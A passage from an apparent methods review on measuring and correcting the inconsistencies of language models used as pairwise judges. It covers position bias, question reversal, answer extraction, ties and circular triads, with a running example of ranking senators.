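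However, this cannot make 13% the correct average. When two verdicts on a pair contradict each other, exactly one is wrong, so contradictions on 39% of pairs mean that at least 19.5% of all verdicts are wrong, however the errors are spread across pairs. The error rate is that low only if the model is right every time its two verdicts agree. If errors are independent and equally likely in both orders, an uneven spread across pairs pushes the average above 26.6%. For example, a model that guessed on 78% of pairs and was always right on the rest would contradict itself on 39% of pairs, and 39% of its verdicts would be wrong.

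The equal-error formula also cannot produce more than 50% disagreement, but Gemini's judgements in the two orders disagreed on 77% of the abstracts and 88% of the slogans. Its errors must therefore depend on the order. For example, error rates of 6% in one order and 93% in the other would produce 88% disagreement. Li considered only rates between 0 and 50%, which cannot produce more than 50% disagreement, so for Gemini, at least, the finding that the two rates are similar results from this limit.

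All these calculations assume that one poem in each pair is better. If the two poems are equally good, neither verdict is an error, and contradictory verdicts show only that the model has no stable preference between them. For most scales, reporting order-swap disagreement is safer than converting it into an error rate.

### Correcting for the order

The most direct remedy is to ask about every pair in both orders and use all the answers. A model that always picks the first item will then give every senator the same number of wins, so it can no longer produce an alphabetical scale. For 102 senators, this takes 10,302 questions instead of 5,151.

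Counting each contradiction as a tie, with half a win for each item, produces the same Bradley-Terry scores as counting the two orders as separate comparisons, because each item still gets half the wins. But treating the two orders as independent observations would double the apparent sample size, so *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), which ranks models by the quality of their research ideas, counts each pair once. It also lists the pairs whose winner depends on the order, since an average would hide them.

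Randomising which item comes first in each question requires no extra questions. Every item gets the advantage about half the time, so the bias turns into noise. However, the researcher can't see which verdicts a swap would have changed, and some items will come first more often than others by chance.

If the researcher records the order, a Bradley-Terry model can correct for it with one extra number, $b$. When item $i$ comes first,

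$$\log \frac{P(i \text{ beats } j)}{P(j \text{ beats } i)} = s_i - s_j + b,$$

and when it comes second, $b$ is subtracted instead. A positive $b$ means that the model favours the first item. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, trace this version of the model to a 1977 paper by Davidson and Beaver, and *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends it over simple win rates. It allows for the fact that order matters most in close pairs. If $b$ is 1.1, the first of two equal items wins 75% of the time, but an item that is 5 points ahead wins about 98% of the time even when it comes second.

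A researcher who has judgements in both orders can estimate $b$ from the contradictions alone. Under this model, the number of pairs where the item shown first wins both times, divided by the number where the item shown second wins both times, is about $e^{2b}$. A ratio of nine to one gives a $b$ of 1.1.

Researchers can estimate the order term even if each pair appears in only one order, but some designs make this impossible. For example, if a researcher compares every other senator only with Manchin and always names Manchin first, an advantage for the first name can't be distinguished from Manchin being more liberal. Asking about some of the pairs in both orders solves the problem.

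Cai and colleagues tested five order-sensitive models with 95% of the pairs in one order. A Bradley-Terry fit that ignored the order became much worse at predicting human preferences, while fits with an order term remained stable. Li reports that the error-rate method outperforms a Bradley-Terry model with a bias term. But that comparison pooled the answers from both orders, so the bias term could not represent an advantage for the first item.

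An order term also avoids a distortion that comes from averaging the results of the two orders. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that averaging removes the model's lean towards one position but shrinks the distances between scores. If $D$ is the model's chance of picking the first of two equally good items minus its chance of picking the second, distances between close items shrink to about $1 - D^2$ of their true size. A model that picks the first of two equal items 90% of the time has a $D$ of 0.8, so close items appear about 36% as far apart as they are. Larger distances shrink proportionally less. For the same model, a true difference of 1 becomes about 0.4 and a difference of 4 becomes about 2.6, so multiplying all the scores by a constant would not restore the scale.

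*What Proves You Wrong* avoids this by leaving the contradictory pairs out of the Bradley-Terry fit, which has the opposite effect on distances. If the order-term model holds and the two answers are independent, the odds that $i$ rather than $j$ wins in both orders are

$$e^{(s_i - s_j + b)} \times e^{(s_i - s_j - b)} = e^{2(s_i - s_j)}.$$

The order effect cancels out, and every distance between scores doubles. The distances stay in the correct proportions, but the fit includes fewer wins by the lower-scored item, so some scores may become infinite. If that happens, the benchmark reports only the ranking.

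Liu and colleagues tested the order term on 65,208 existing judgements from four collections. Adding it reduced the error in predicting verdicts on new questions by 14–23%. On MT-Bench, the fit ranked an early Claude model above GPT-4 until the term was added, which put GPT-4 first, as human voters had. One judge, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, picked the first answer in more than 99% of its judgements on swapped pairs, and even after the correction its verdicts did not measurably depend on differences in quality.

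## Rewording the question and extracting the answer

A scale can also depend on the wording of the question and on how the researcher's program reads the replies. The result should stay the same if the researcher paraphrases the question, reverses it by asking which senator is more conservative instead of more liberal, or extracts the answer from the reply in a different way. As with the swap test, a change in the result points to a problem only if it is larger than chance would produce.

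### Reversing the question

Reversal can reveal a failure that the swap test misses. Suppose a model always names the better-known of two senators, whatever the question. Swapping the names makes no difference to its answer, so it passes the swap test, but it names the same senator as the more liberal and as the more conservative. Asking both questions in both orders separates this fault from position bias. If Manchin is better known than Collins, the answers could follow any of these patterns:

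| Model's behaviour | More liberal? (Manchin first) | More liberal? (Collins first) | More conservative? (Manchin first) | More conservative? (Collins first) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistently judges Manchin more liberal | Manchin | Manchin | Collins | Collins |
| Names the better-known senator | Manchin | Manchin | Manchin | Manchin |
| Names the first senator | Manchin | Collins | Manchin | Collins |
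| Treats the first senator as more liberal | Manchin | Collins | Collins | Manchin |

A model that treats whichever senator is listed first as more liberal passes the reversal test, because it gives opposite answers to the two questions as long as the order of the senators stays fixed. Neither test can therefore replace the other.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning with Logic*, call consistency under reversal *negation invariance*. They put both questions to a model for every pair, in both orders, and calculate how often the second answer is the opposite of the first:

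$$s_{\text{neg}} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \mathbb{1}\left[\bar{F}(x_i, x_j) = \neg F(x_i, x_j)\right].$$

Here $n$ is the number of items, $F(x_i, x_j)$ is the answer to the normal question with item $i$ first, $\neg F$ is the opposite of that answer, and $\bar{F}$ is the model's answer to the reversed question. The bracket equals 1 if $\neg F$ and $\bar{F}$ match and 0 if they don't. A consistent model scores 100%, random answers score about 50%, and a model that always names the first item scores 0%.

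The researchers reversed each question by changing one word. They asked which summary had "better" or "worse" coherence, which document was "more" or "less" relevant to a query, and whether one event happened "later" or "earlier" than another. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the results are now history:

| Model | Summaries | Documents | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 48.9% | 79.1% | 63.3% |
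| Mistral 7B | 51.2% | 82.1% | 76.9% |
| Phi-3-mini | 75.1% | 39.4% | 73.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 65.8% | 83.4% | 81.7% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 84.9% | 89.2% | 91.1% |

On the summaries, Llama 3 8B did no better than chance, although swapping the order left 76% of its verdicts unchanged. Llama 2 13B had the opposite problem, with 84% negation invariance but only 59% of verdicts unchanged by a swap. Asking models to reason before answering did not reliably help. It raised Llama 3 8B's score on the summaries to 61% but lowered Llama 2 13B's to 40%.

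Training can largely correct the fault, but only if it includes reversed comparisons. When Liu, Guo and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on ordinary comparisons with the contradictions removed, its consistency under swapping rose from 70% to 91%, but its negation invariance fell from 64% to 61%. Adding reversed comparisons raised negation invariance to 88%.

### Reversal in the senators study

Wu and colleagues asked which senator in a pair was "more liberal" when at least one was a Democrat, and which was "more conservative" when both were Republicans. As a check, they switched the cross-party pairs to "more conservative" and fitted the scale again. The new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.997, about the same as the correlation between two runs with identical wording.

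This result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the prompt gave each senator's party and a model could answer most cross-party questions correctly by reading the letters D and R. Cross-party pairs make up only about half of the total, and the rest kept their original wording. The check shows that ChatGPT could handle both questions when the answer was easy, but not that its ranking of senators within each party would hold if the question were reversed.

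The test would also have been difficult to apply to pairs of Republicans. When the researchers asked which of two conservative Republicans was more liberal, ChatGPT often replied that neither was, because both were conservative. It also often declined to say which of two Republicans was more pro-choice, but would say which was more pro-life. Logically, the less conservative of two senators is the more liberal one, but in ordinary English "more liberal" can suggest that the senator is liberal. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) notes a similar problem with moral questions, where neither changing "approve" to "oppose" nor rewriting the whole question produces a perfect logical opposite. Some disagreement between answers to a question and its reversal may therefore come from the language rather than the model.

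### Paraphrasing the question

A paraphrase avoids this problem because it asks for the same answer in the same direction. Yagubyan tested two prompt templates on ten questions. One began "You are an impartial judge", and the other asked the model to act as "a fair and unbiased evaluator" and gave step-by-step instructions. Two judges each answered every question 20 times with each template. The majority verdict changed between templates in 5 of the 20 combinations of judge and question (25%).

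Chance probably explains only one or two of these changes, since Yagubyan estimates that the majority of 20 answers matches the majority of 50 about 97% of the time. However, the 95% confidence interval for the rate of changes runs from about 11% to 47%, and the pairs were chosen to be close. The step-by-step instructions may also have changed how the models approached the task, in which case the second template was more than a paraphrase.

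Li tested whether the wording changed a model's estimated error rate, not whether it changed the winner. The original prompt began by telling the model it was an expert evaluator of the type of text being judged, such as short poems. Averaged over the six models, the estimated error rate changed by 38.9% when the prompt left out the type of text, 36.5% when the question was in Chinese, and 35.4% when the introduction was dropped. These are relative changes, so a rise from 4% to 5.5% would count as 37.5%, and the averages ignore whether the rate went up or down. Across the three variants, Qwen's estimated error rate rose by an average of 66% and Claude's by 2.5%, while Gemini's fell by 18%.

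Li's error rates are doubtful for the reasons given earlier, but the order-swap disagreement that Li observed directly also changed a great deal with the wording. Qwen's disagreement on scientific abstracts rose from 20% to 71% when the question was in Chinese. ChatGPT's disagreement on poems fell from 39% to 19% when the prompt no longer mentioned poems. A small change of wording can thus make a judge more or less sensitive to order.

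Other experiments found smaller effects on overall accuracy. *Joint Consistency* (2026) compared three prompts for judging solutions to competition mathematics problems: one that asked for a probability, a paraphrase of it, and one that asked only which solution was better. Overall accuracy was similar for all three, although it differed by 5.3 percentage points in one setting. This is consistent with Yagubyan's result, because two prompts can be equally accurate while making mistakes on different pairs.

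A researcher with no answer key can use the swap test to help choose a wording. Liu, Guo and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write ten paraphrases of each comparison prompt. The paraphrases that made a model less sensitive to order generally also brought its verdicts closer to human ones. This is only a correlation, and a paraphrase could produce stable answers while slightly changing the question.

Using several wordings makes the scale less dependent on any one of them. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) tested models on comparisons of things like the sizes of cities, using six templates in two orders, for twelve questions per pair. A model that gets six of the twelve right has 50% accuracy on that pair. It might be guessing, or it might be getting every "larger" question right and every "smaller" question wrong, so researchers should also compare the results for each wording.

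### Changing the language

A model's accuracy can also depend on the language of the texts, which matters to researchers comparing texts from several countries. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) had seven models, including GPT-5.1, choose between a right and a wrong answer to exam questions that professional translators had put into 14 languages. When both answers were in the same language, the models were most accurate in European languages, less accurate in Asian ones, and least accurate in Swahili and Yoruba, where some were close to chance.

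The researchers then paired an English answer with one in another language. If language made no difference, a model would be equally accurate whether the right answer was in English or in the other language. When the question was in English, most models did better if the right answer was also in English, which means they favoured English answers regardless of correctness. When the question was in the other language, some models still favoured English, while others favoured the language of the question.

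A party manifesto's position on a scale could therefore partly depend on its language if the manifestos are compared in their original languages. Asking every question in English would not remove this bias, because Zhou and colleagues found that the language of the answers mattered more than the language of the question. Translating all the texts into one language would remove the language difference but might introduce errors. A researcher can test for the bias by translating some of the texts and checking whether their positions change.

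### Extracting the winner from the reply

Models often reply with an explanation, so the researcher has to extract the winner from it. When Wu and colleagues asked about Ed Markey and Cory Booker, ChatGPT wrote several sentences about each senator's record and a warning that political positions can change. The researchers pasted each reply into a second prompt and asked ChatGPT which senator the text described as "more liberal, more progressive, or less conservative". They told it to return the other senator's name if the text called one more conservative or more moderate, and to reply "Tie" if it made neither kind of comparison.

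The researchers corrected irregular answers by hand and read a sample of the rest. They found occasional mistakes, which showed no pattern and did not recur when they repeated the comparisons. However, one of the rules could produce a systematic error. It treated the more moderate senator as the less liberal one. That is usually right for two Democrats, but the same prompt also handled cross-party pairs. If the model's only answer was that Manchin was more moderate than Ted Cruz, the rule would make Cruz the more liberal.

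Extraction errors can make a coherent model look incoherent. Suppose a model always gives the same answer to two versions of a question, but the program that extracts its answers picks the wrong name from 15% of replies, independently each time. The two extracted answers will then disagree on 2 × 0.15 × 0.85 = 25.5% of pairs.

Attia and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing Which, Not How Much*, found an effect of this size in real data. They asked models which party placed most emphasis on an issue, and checked whether the model also rated that party highest when asked about each party separately. They first extracted the comparisons from prose by finding a phrase such as "most emphasis" and taking the nearest party name. Agreement was 58.0% with this method, and rose to 86.2% when they had the models end each reply with a tagged line, such as "MOST:" followed by a party's name.

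Choosing the nearest name often gives the wrong party. In the sentence "The Justice Party, unlike the Democratic Party, places most emphasis on welfare", the program would choose the Democratic Party. For 24.6% of replies, it recorded the same party as placing both the most and the least emphasis on an issue. Attia and Chudziak also ran a version in which the prompt contained the correct answers, so they knew which answers the models should give. The program extracted the right answer from prose 72.3% of the time and from the tagged line 95.6% of the time.

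A tagged line lets the model explain its answer first and is still easy for the program to read. Six of the seven models always included the line, but the other did so only 77% of the time. Using a second model to read the replies, as Wu and colleagues did, can also work well. In *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (2026), human annotators found that a Qwen 3 model extracted answers with 95–99% accuracy, depending on the task.

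Extraction errors may also differ between models and languages, which can distort comparisons. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), a program that searched for a fixed pattern failed to find an answer in 97.6% of one small model's replies to a set of science questions, but it failed on almost none of the replies from a larger model in the same family. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) describes a widely available program that misreads some French and German numbers because it expects English punctuation. A researcher could mistake either problem for a lack of ability in the model.

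Sometimes the results suggest that the program is at fault. An early version of *JudgeSense* (2026), a test of sensitivity to wording, included a question asking whether a text contained factual errors. A "yes" counted against the text here but in its favour on the other questions, so the program recorded consistent judges as inconsistent. The rate of apparent inconsistency was nearly identical for every model, which suggested that the test was causing it.

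### Forcing a choice or allowing ties

The researcher also has to decide whether to let the model answer that two items are equal. A forced choice produces a winner for every pair, even when the model has no basis for choosing. When Li's texts consisted of invented words, Qwen's forced choices contradicted each other on 99.9% of pairs when the order was swapped, because it was choosing almost entirely by position.

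Allowing ties avoids some of these arbitrary choices but narrows the scale. Suppose a model that is forced to choose names Manchin over Collins in seven of ten answers. The estimated distance between the two senators is then $\ln(7/3) = 0.85$. If the model may declare a tie, it might name Manchin three times and Collins once, and call the other six a tie. Counting each tie as half a win for each senator gives 6 to 4, and the distance falls to $\ln(6/4) = 0.41$. Two studies of the same senators could produce different distances just because one of them allowed ties.

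Models may pick a winner even when they are allowed to declare a tie. Yagubyan's judges usually did, although their separate ratings of the two answers differed on average by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of ten. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) tested judgements of how relevant documents were to a search, and ties became more common as the documents became harder to tell apart. But the models never said that the documents were equal in about three quarters of these ties, which were counted as ties because the models chose a different document when the order was swapped, each time with a confidence above 0.95.

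The same label can cover refusals and replies that the program could not read. In the senators study, a reply that neither Republican was liberal would have become a tie, pulling the two senators' scores closer together. Li replaced missing answers with random choices, which adds noise instead. If researchers keep the full replies and record ties, refusals and unreadable answers separately, they can refit the scale with different rules for handling them and see whether the scores change.

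## Checking the judgements against one another

A researcher can also compare a model's answers about different pairs without asking new questions. If a model names Sanders as more liberal than Manchin, and Manchin as more liberal than Collins, it should also name Sanders as more liberal than Collins. Judgements that always follow this rule are *transitive*. If the model names Collins instead, the three judgements form a *circular triad*, and no ranking of the three senators agrees with all of them.

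### Counting circular triads

In 1940, the statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith showed how to count circular triads from each item's number of wins. Among any three items, either one item beats both of the others or each item wins once, and only the second case is circular. An item with $a$ wins beats both of the others in $a(a-1)/2$ triples. Adding this up over all items gives the number of transitive triples, and the remaining triples are circular. For $n$ items, where item $i$ has $a_i$ wins, the number of circular triads is therefore

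$$d = \frac{n(n-1)(2n-1)}{12} - \frac{1}{2}\sum_i a_i^2.$$

Suppose five items, A to E, have 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1 wins. Then

$$d = \frac{5 \times 4 \times 9}{12} - \frac{16+4+4+1+1}{2} = 15 - 13 = 2.$$

A single odd answer can produce this result. If the model follows the order A, B, C, D, E on nine of the ten pairs but prefers E to B, that one answer creates both circular triads (B, C, E and B, D, E). The effect of an odd answer depends on how far apart the two items are in the ranking. With 102 senators, reversing the answer for the first and last creates 100 circular triads, while reversing the answer for two neighbours creates none, because the answers still form a consistent ranking. The test therefore misses isolated errors between neighbours, which are probably the most common kind.

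If a model answers at random, a quarter of all triples are circular on average. Five items form ten triples, so random answers produce 2.5 circular triples on average. They produce two or fewer 47% of the time and none 12% of the time, so finding none among five items is only weak evidence of consistency. With seven items, random answers form a perfect order only about once in 400 attempts. The 102 senators form 171,700 triples, of which random answers would make about 42,925 circular, with a standard deviation of only about 180, so even slightly consistent answers would be distinguishable from random ones.

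Kendall's *coefficient of consistence* compares the count with the largest number possible:

$$\zeta = 1 - \frac{d}{d_{\max}}, \qquad d_{\max} = \begin{cases} n(n^2-1)/24 & \text{if } n \text{ is odd,} \\ n(n^2-4)/24 & \text{if } n \text{ is even.} \end{cases}$$

The coefficient is 1 for a perfect order and 0 when there are as many circular triads as possible. Five items can have at most five circular triads, so the example, which has two, scores 0.6. Random answers average 0.5 with five items but only 0.03 with 102, so coefficients from sets of different sizes are not comparable. The share of triples that are circular is easier to interpret, because random answers average 25% whatever the number of items.

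Researchers can also estimate this share without comparing every pair. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) counts circular triads only among triples for which the model has judged all three pairs. If the model judges a random 40% of the pairs, about 6% of triples meet this condition, which is still about 11,000 triples for 102 senators.

Ties complicate the count because Kendall's formula assumes that every comparison has a winner. *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties* (2017) distinguishes seven kinds of triple when ties are possible, instead of two. The senators study recorded ties, so applying the test to it would require this extended version. But some inconsistencies involving ties are harmless. A model might rate Manchin and Collins as equal, and Collins and Murkowski as equal, but rate Manchin as more liberal than Murkowski.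 This can happen if the model declares a tie whenever a difference is small, because two small differences can add up to a noticeable one.

### How often models contradict themselves

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025), two OpenAI models compared the answers that three chatbots gave to a standard set of instructions. The researchers asked about each pair in both orders, averaged the model's probabilities, and treated averages between 47.5% and 52.5% as ties. Their first measure is the percentage of instructions for which the three verdicts fit no order:

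| Quality of the three chatbots | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| All far apart | 4.0% | 21.4% |
| Best far ahead, other two close | 6.0% | 22.5% |
| Top two close, worst far behind | 4.0% | 22.9% |
| All close | 8.5% | 20.9% |

GPT-4-Turbo gave contradictory judgements about twice as often when all three chatbots were close as when all three were far apart. GPT-3.5-Turbo, the weaker judge, gave them on more than a fifth of the instructions in every case.

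This measure doesn't reflect the size of a contradiction. If A always beats B and B always beats C, the result is the same whether A beats C 49% of the time or never. The second measure, *soft non-transitivity deviation*, does reflect size. It converts the probabilities for two of the pairs into Bradley-Terry distances, uses them to predict the probability for the third pair, and calculates how far the prediction is from the actual figure. It does this for each of the three pairs and averages the results. For GPT-4-Turbo the deviation rose from 0.11 when the chatbots were far apart to 0.14 when they were close, while for GPT-3.5-Turbo it stayed near 0.26.

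Most of GPT-4-Turbo's contradictions were related to position bias. When the three chatbots were close, it contradicted itself on 68 instructions. On 67 of these, swapping the order of the answers changed at least one of its verdicts.

Newer judges still produce circular triads, some much more often than others. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a collection of judgements on long answers, reports violation rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5.

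Averages can hide a few very bad cases. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four models compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. When the models judged coherence, only 0.8% to 4.1% of triples were circular on average, but between a third and a half of the documents had at least one circular triple. That alone isn't alarming, because eight summaries form 56 triples and one odd answer can make several of them circular. But on its worst document, Mistral Small 3.1 produced 17 circular triples, more than the 14 expected from random answers.

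Feng and colleagues measure contradictions by the smallest number of answers that would have to change to produce a consistent ranking, with ties allowed. The five-item example above has two circular triads, but only one answer would have to change. Their study counts answers from both presentation orders, so every pair that fails the swap test adds at least one change, and the measure mixes position bias with circular triads. Human judgements were not especially consistent by this measure either, and on the harder questions about 6.5 of every 30 would have had to change.

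### The effect of written reasoning

Liu, Guo and colleagues, who also devised the measure of consistency under reversal, test transitivity on small subsets of items. They draw up to 1,000 random subsets of $K$ items and calculate the share in which the judgements contain no circle of any length:

$$s_{\text{tran}}(K) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}\left[\text{subset } m \text{ contains no circle}\right],$$

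where $M$ is the number of subsets. With five items, there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible sets of answers, of which 120 form a consistent order, so random answers score about 12%. The measure is strict because one circular triad is enough for the whole subset to fail. It also works when some comparisons are missing. If A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, and the model has not judged the other two pairs, there is a circle but no circular triad.

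The researchers tested ten models on three tasks, with and without written reasoning before each answer. Reasoning lowered the score in 29 of the 30 combinations and left it unchanged in the other. The results for judging the coherence of summaries include:

| Model | Direct answer | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 95.1% | 64.7% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 93.1% | 79.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 91.0% | 65.0% |
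| GPT-3.5 | 82.5% | 63.3% |

They suggest that the model applies a slightly different standard each time it writes out its reasoning. It might give more weight to a summary's logical order in one comparison and to its grammar in the next.

Xu and colleagues also found that reasoning increased contradictions. When the three chatbots were close in quality, the number of instructions on which GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts contradicted one another rose from 68 to 153. But reasoning also made the verdicts less sensitive to the order of the answers. The number of instructions on which all three verdicts stayed the same when the order was swapped rose from 217 to 301.

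More circular triads do not necessarily mean worse judgements. With reasoning, DeepSeek-V2's judgements of the summaries became less transitive, but their agreement with human judges rose slightly, from 72.7% to 74.9%. These models are also old, and in Feng and colleagues' tests of newer ones, deeper reasoning made judges slightly more consistent. Having the model write its own criteria for a question before judging the answers helped more, reducing the number of changes needed by 11%.

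### Consistent answers without knowledge

The alphabetical scale from the first section has no circular triads and a coefficient of consistence of 1, because the alphabet is a consistent order.

Randomising the order of the names would expose this fault. A model that always picks the first name would then choose a random winner for each pair, and about a quarter of the triples would be circular. Randomisation wouldn't expose a fixed preference for some property of the items themselves. If the model always names the better-known senator, or the longer of two texts, its answers will be transitive whatever order the items appear in.

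GPT-3.5-Turbo seems to have had this problem in Xu and colleagues' study. On more than 96% of the instructions, at least one of its three verdicts depended on the order of the answers. But when the researchers stopped treating near-even averages as ties, its contradiction rate fell from over 20% to between 0.3% and 2%, about the same as GPT-4-Turbo's. They suggest that averaging over the two answer orders removed the position bias but left other fixed biases, such as a preference for longer answers, which produced a consistent ranking unrelated to quality.

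Position bias may similarly explain Mistral 7B's score of 95% in the table above. Swapping the order changed 40% of its verdicts on the same summaries. If the prompts always listed the summaries in the same sequence, this bias would have made its answers more transitive.

Perfect transitivity is therefore weak evidence that a model's judgements reflect any information about the items. A high rate of circular triads is more informative, because it means the judgements follow no stable order for at least some of the items.

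### Whether one scale can explain the answers

Some circular triads are compatible with a Bradley-Terry scale. In the first section's example, A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. If the researcher asks about each pair once, the three answers will form a circle with probability

$$0.8 \times 0.7 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.3 \times 0.9 = 0.11.$$

A model with a single underlying order can still produce circular triads if its answers vary randomly around that order. To test whether chance explains all of the circular triads, a researcher can fit the scale to the model's answers, simulate many sets of answers from it, and check whether the real answers contain more circular triads than the simulated sets do.

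The best-known attempt to show that a single scale fits a model's answers tested the model's preferences rather than its judgements of fact. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models which they preferred in pairs of outcomes drawn from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They asked about each pair in both orders, combined the answers, and fitted a version of Thurstone's model, which gives each outcome a *utility*, a number for how much the language model prefers it. In the largest models, less than 1% of sampled triples were circular, and the utilities predicted choices better as models became more capable. They concluded that large models have coherent value systems.

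*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) shows how combining answers can make a model look more coherent than it is. Five models, including GPT-5.2, had to choose the morally worse of two acts. Six sets of questions each compared seven kinds of wrong, such as physical harm, unfairness and disloyalty. Each set was presented in two orders, so the five models produced 60 sets of answers. The more probable answers all fitted one ranking in 60% of these sets, but the model gave every one of those answers a probability of at least 90% in only 13% of the sets.

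Wasson and colleagues then averaged each model's probabilities over its 12 sets. Four of the five models now had a consistent ranking, with physical harm as the worst wrong and disloyalty as the least bad. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, this average ranking matched none of the 12 sets.

The individual sets were far from random, since random answers would fit one ranking of seven items only about once in 400 sets. However, position may have produced some of that consistency. Reversing the order changed the ranking, or the pattern of contradictions, in 26 of 30 cases. Many of these changes may have been small, since two neighbours swapping places counts as a change, but one of Grok's rankings was almost completely reversed. Averaging both orders is reasonable if a model chooses by position only when it has no preference, because the average will then be close to 50%. Averaging is misleading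 when the two orders produce different rankings, as they did here.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested the single-scale assumption more directly in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time. If the answers come from one scale with the same kind of random noise for every item, A must beat C at least 70% of the time. This condition, *strong stochastic transitivity*, holds for the Bradley-Terry model and many others. Chawla and colleagues asked seven open models about 50 items in each of four areas: moral dilemmas, jokes, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. In nearly every case, the answers violated the condition more than chance would explain, even with the wording and the order fixed.

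Chawla and colleagues propose that a model's answers come from several orderings, each consistent in itself, and that a different one may apply each time. For example, suppose three senators rank differently on three issues:

| Issue | Most liberal | Middle | Least liberal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic policy | A | B | C |
| Social policy | B | C | A |
| Foreign policy | C | A | B |

If the model considers one issue at random each time, it will name A over B in two thirds of its answers to that pair, and likewise B over C and C over A. A Bradley-Terry fit would give all three senators the same score, even though the model distinguishes clearly between them on every issue.

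A mixture of orderings often predicted new answers better than a single scale, even on factual questions. For example, DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers about city populations behaved like a mixture of about three orderings. But in eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the answers broke the condition even though the fitted mixture had effectively one ordering, so a mixture of orderings can't be the whole explanation for why answers break it.

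The table also shows that circular judgements can be reasonable. A careful expert who named whichever senator was more liberal on two of the three issues would choose A over B, B over C, and C over A every time. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, cite a 1969 study by the psychologist Amos Tversky in which people reported circular (intransitive) preferences. They add that later research found such violations mostly among options of nearly equal value, and that large ones are rare after accounting for random variation. Circular triads are therefore a reason to suspect a model's judgements if the senators are far apart on the scale, but noise or a mixture of issues is a likely explanation if they are close together.

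### Comparing the judgements with other answers

A researcher can also ask for the same information in another form and check whether the answers agree. Attia and Chudziak asked seven models how much emphasis eight political parties, four from Japan and four from South Korea, placed on ten issues. The correct answers came from the Manifesto Project, whose coders record what percentage of a party's election manifesto concerns each issue. In one version, the model chose which of a country's four parties emphasised an issue most and which emphasised it least. In the other, it rated one party's emphasis on a four-level scale, from not a stated priority (under 1% of the manifesto) to a core priority (over 10%).

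The main results leave out one issue whose name misled the models. The last column shows the score for giving the same answer every time, using whichever answer worked best:

| Task | Models correct | Best constant answer |
|---|---|---|
| Name the party with the most emphasis | 58.1% | 22.2% |
| Name the party with the least emphasis | 48.3% | 27.8% |
| Rate one party exactly | 22.4% | 37.9% |
| Rate one party to within one level | 58.8% | 80.7% |

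The models were far better than a fixed guess at comparing parties, but worse than a fixed guess at rating them. Most of the rating errors were too high. The models rated an issue as a moderate or core priority 72% of the time, when the correct figure was 34%. Because most of the errors were in the same direction, the ratings could still put the parties in roughly the right order. When the ratings singled out one party as the highest, it was the correct one 53% of the time, compared with 60% for the direct comparison, a difference that could be due to chance.

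The models' two kinds of answer also mostly agreed with each other, 86.2% of the time for the party with the most emphasis and 77.5% for the party with the least. These rates are much higher than the accuracy of either kind of answer, so agreement between the answers to two forms of a question is not evidence that the answers are right.

When the prompt contained all four parties' correct levels, the share of exact ratings rose to 95.6%, and agreement between the two kinds of answer rose to about 97%. The models could evidently use the four-level scale, so the likely problem was that they had not learned the parties' levels. Writers often describe one party as keener on welfare than another but seldom give the percentage of a manifesto devoted to welfare. Because the prompt contained the answers, though, the experiment can't rule out that the models had learned roughly how much each party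 emphasised welfare but could not convert that into a level.

These results support using comparisons for political questions, with some limits. The models chose among four parties instead of two, and the study measured how much parties wrote about an issue, not their position on it. On issues where all the parties gave similar emphasis, the models did not clearly beat chance. The advantage of comparisons may also depend on the subject. For quantities that texts state as numbers, such as the lengths of rivers, *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* found that a model's own estimates ordered items better than its direct comparisons did.

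Ford and colleagues applied a stricter test that covers the distances between items as well as their order. They described a person's tastes to a model and asked it about flights, apartments and hotels. They asked for the most the person would pay for an item, and how much the price of one offer would have to change to make it as attractive as another.

The two kinds of answer should be consistent. Suppose a model's answers imply that a traveller would pay up to $400 for flight X and $500 for flight Y. If X costs $220 and Y costs $360, X is worth $180 more to the traveller than its price, and Y $140 more. The model's answer to how much cheaper Y would have to be to match X should then be $40. The researchers asked six models 300 such questions, 15 times each, and searched for the set of item values that best reproduced the average answers.

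No single set of values could reproduce all of any model's answers. The questions fell into nine groups, each about one kind of item and one person's tastes. Five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, failed this test in all nine groups, and Qwen 3.6 27B failed in four. Qwen had the largest average error of the six for both flights and hotels, so its answers were not more coherent. They probably varied more from one repetition to the next, which makes a contradiction harder to prove. Even with the best-fitting set of values, the typical error was 2–6% of the price for flights and apartments and 19–45% for hotels.

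In 2–13% of the comparisons, depending on the model, its answers to the two kinds of question clearly favoured opposite offers. More often, they favoured the same offer but disagreed about how much better it was. A model can thus rank items consistently while contradicting itself about the distances between them, so a low rate of circular triads does not justify trusting the spacing of a scale. People's stated willingness to pay also depends on how a question is framed, and Ford and colleagues did not ask people the same questions, so it is unclear whether the models were less consistent than people.

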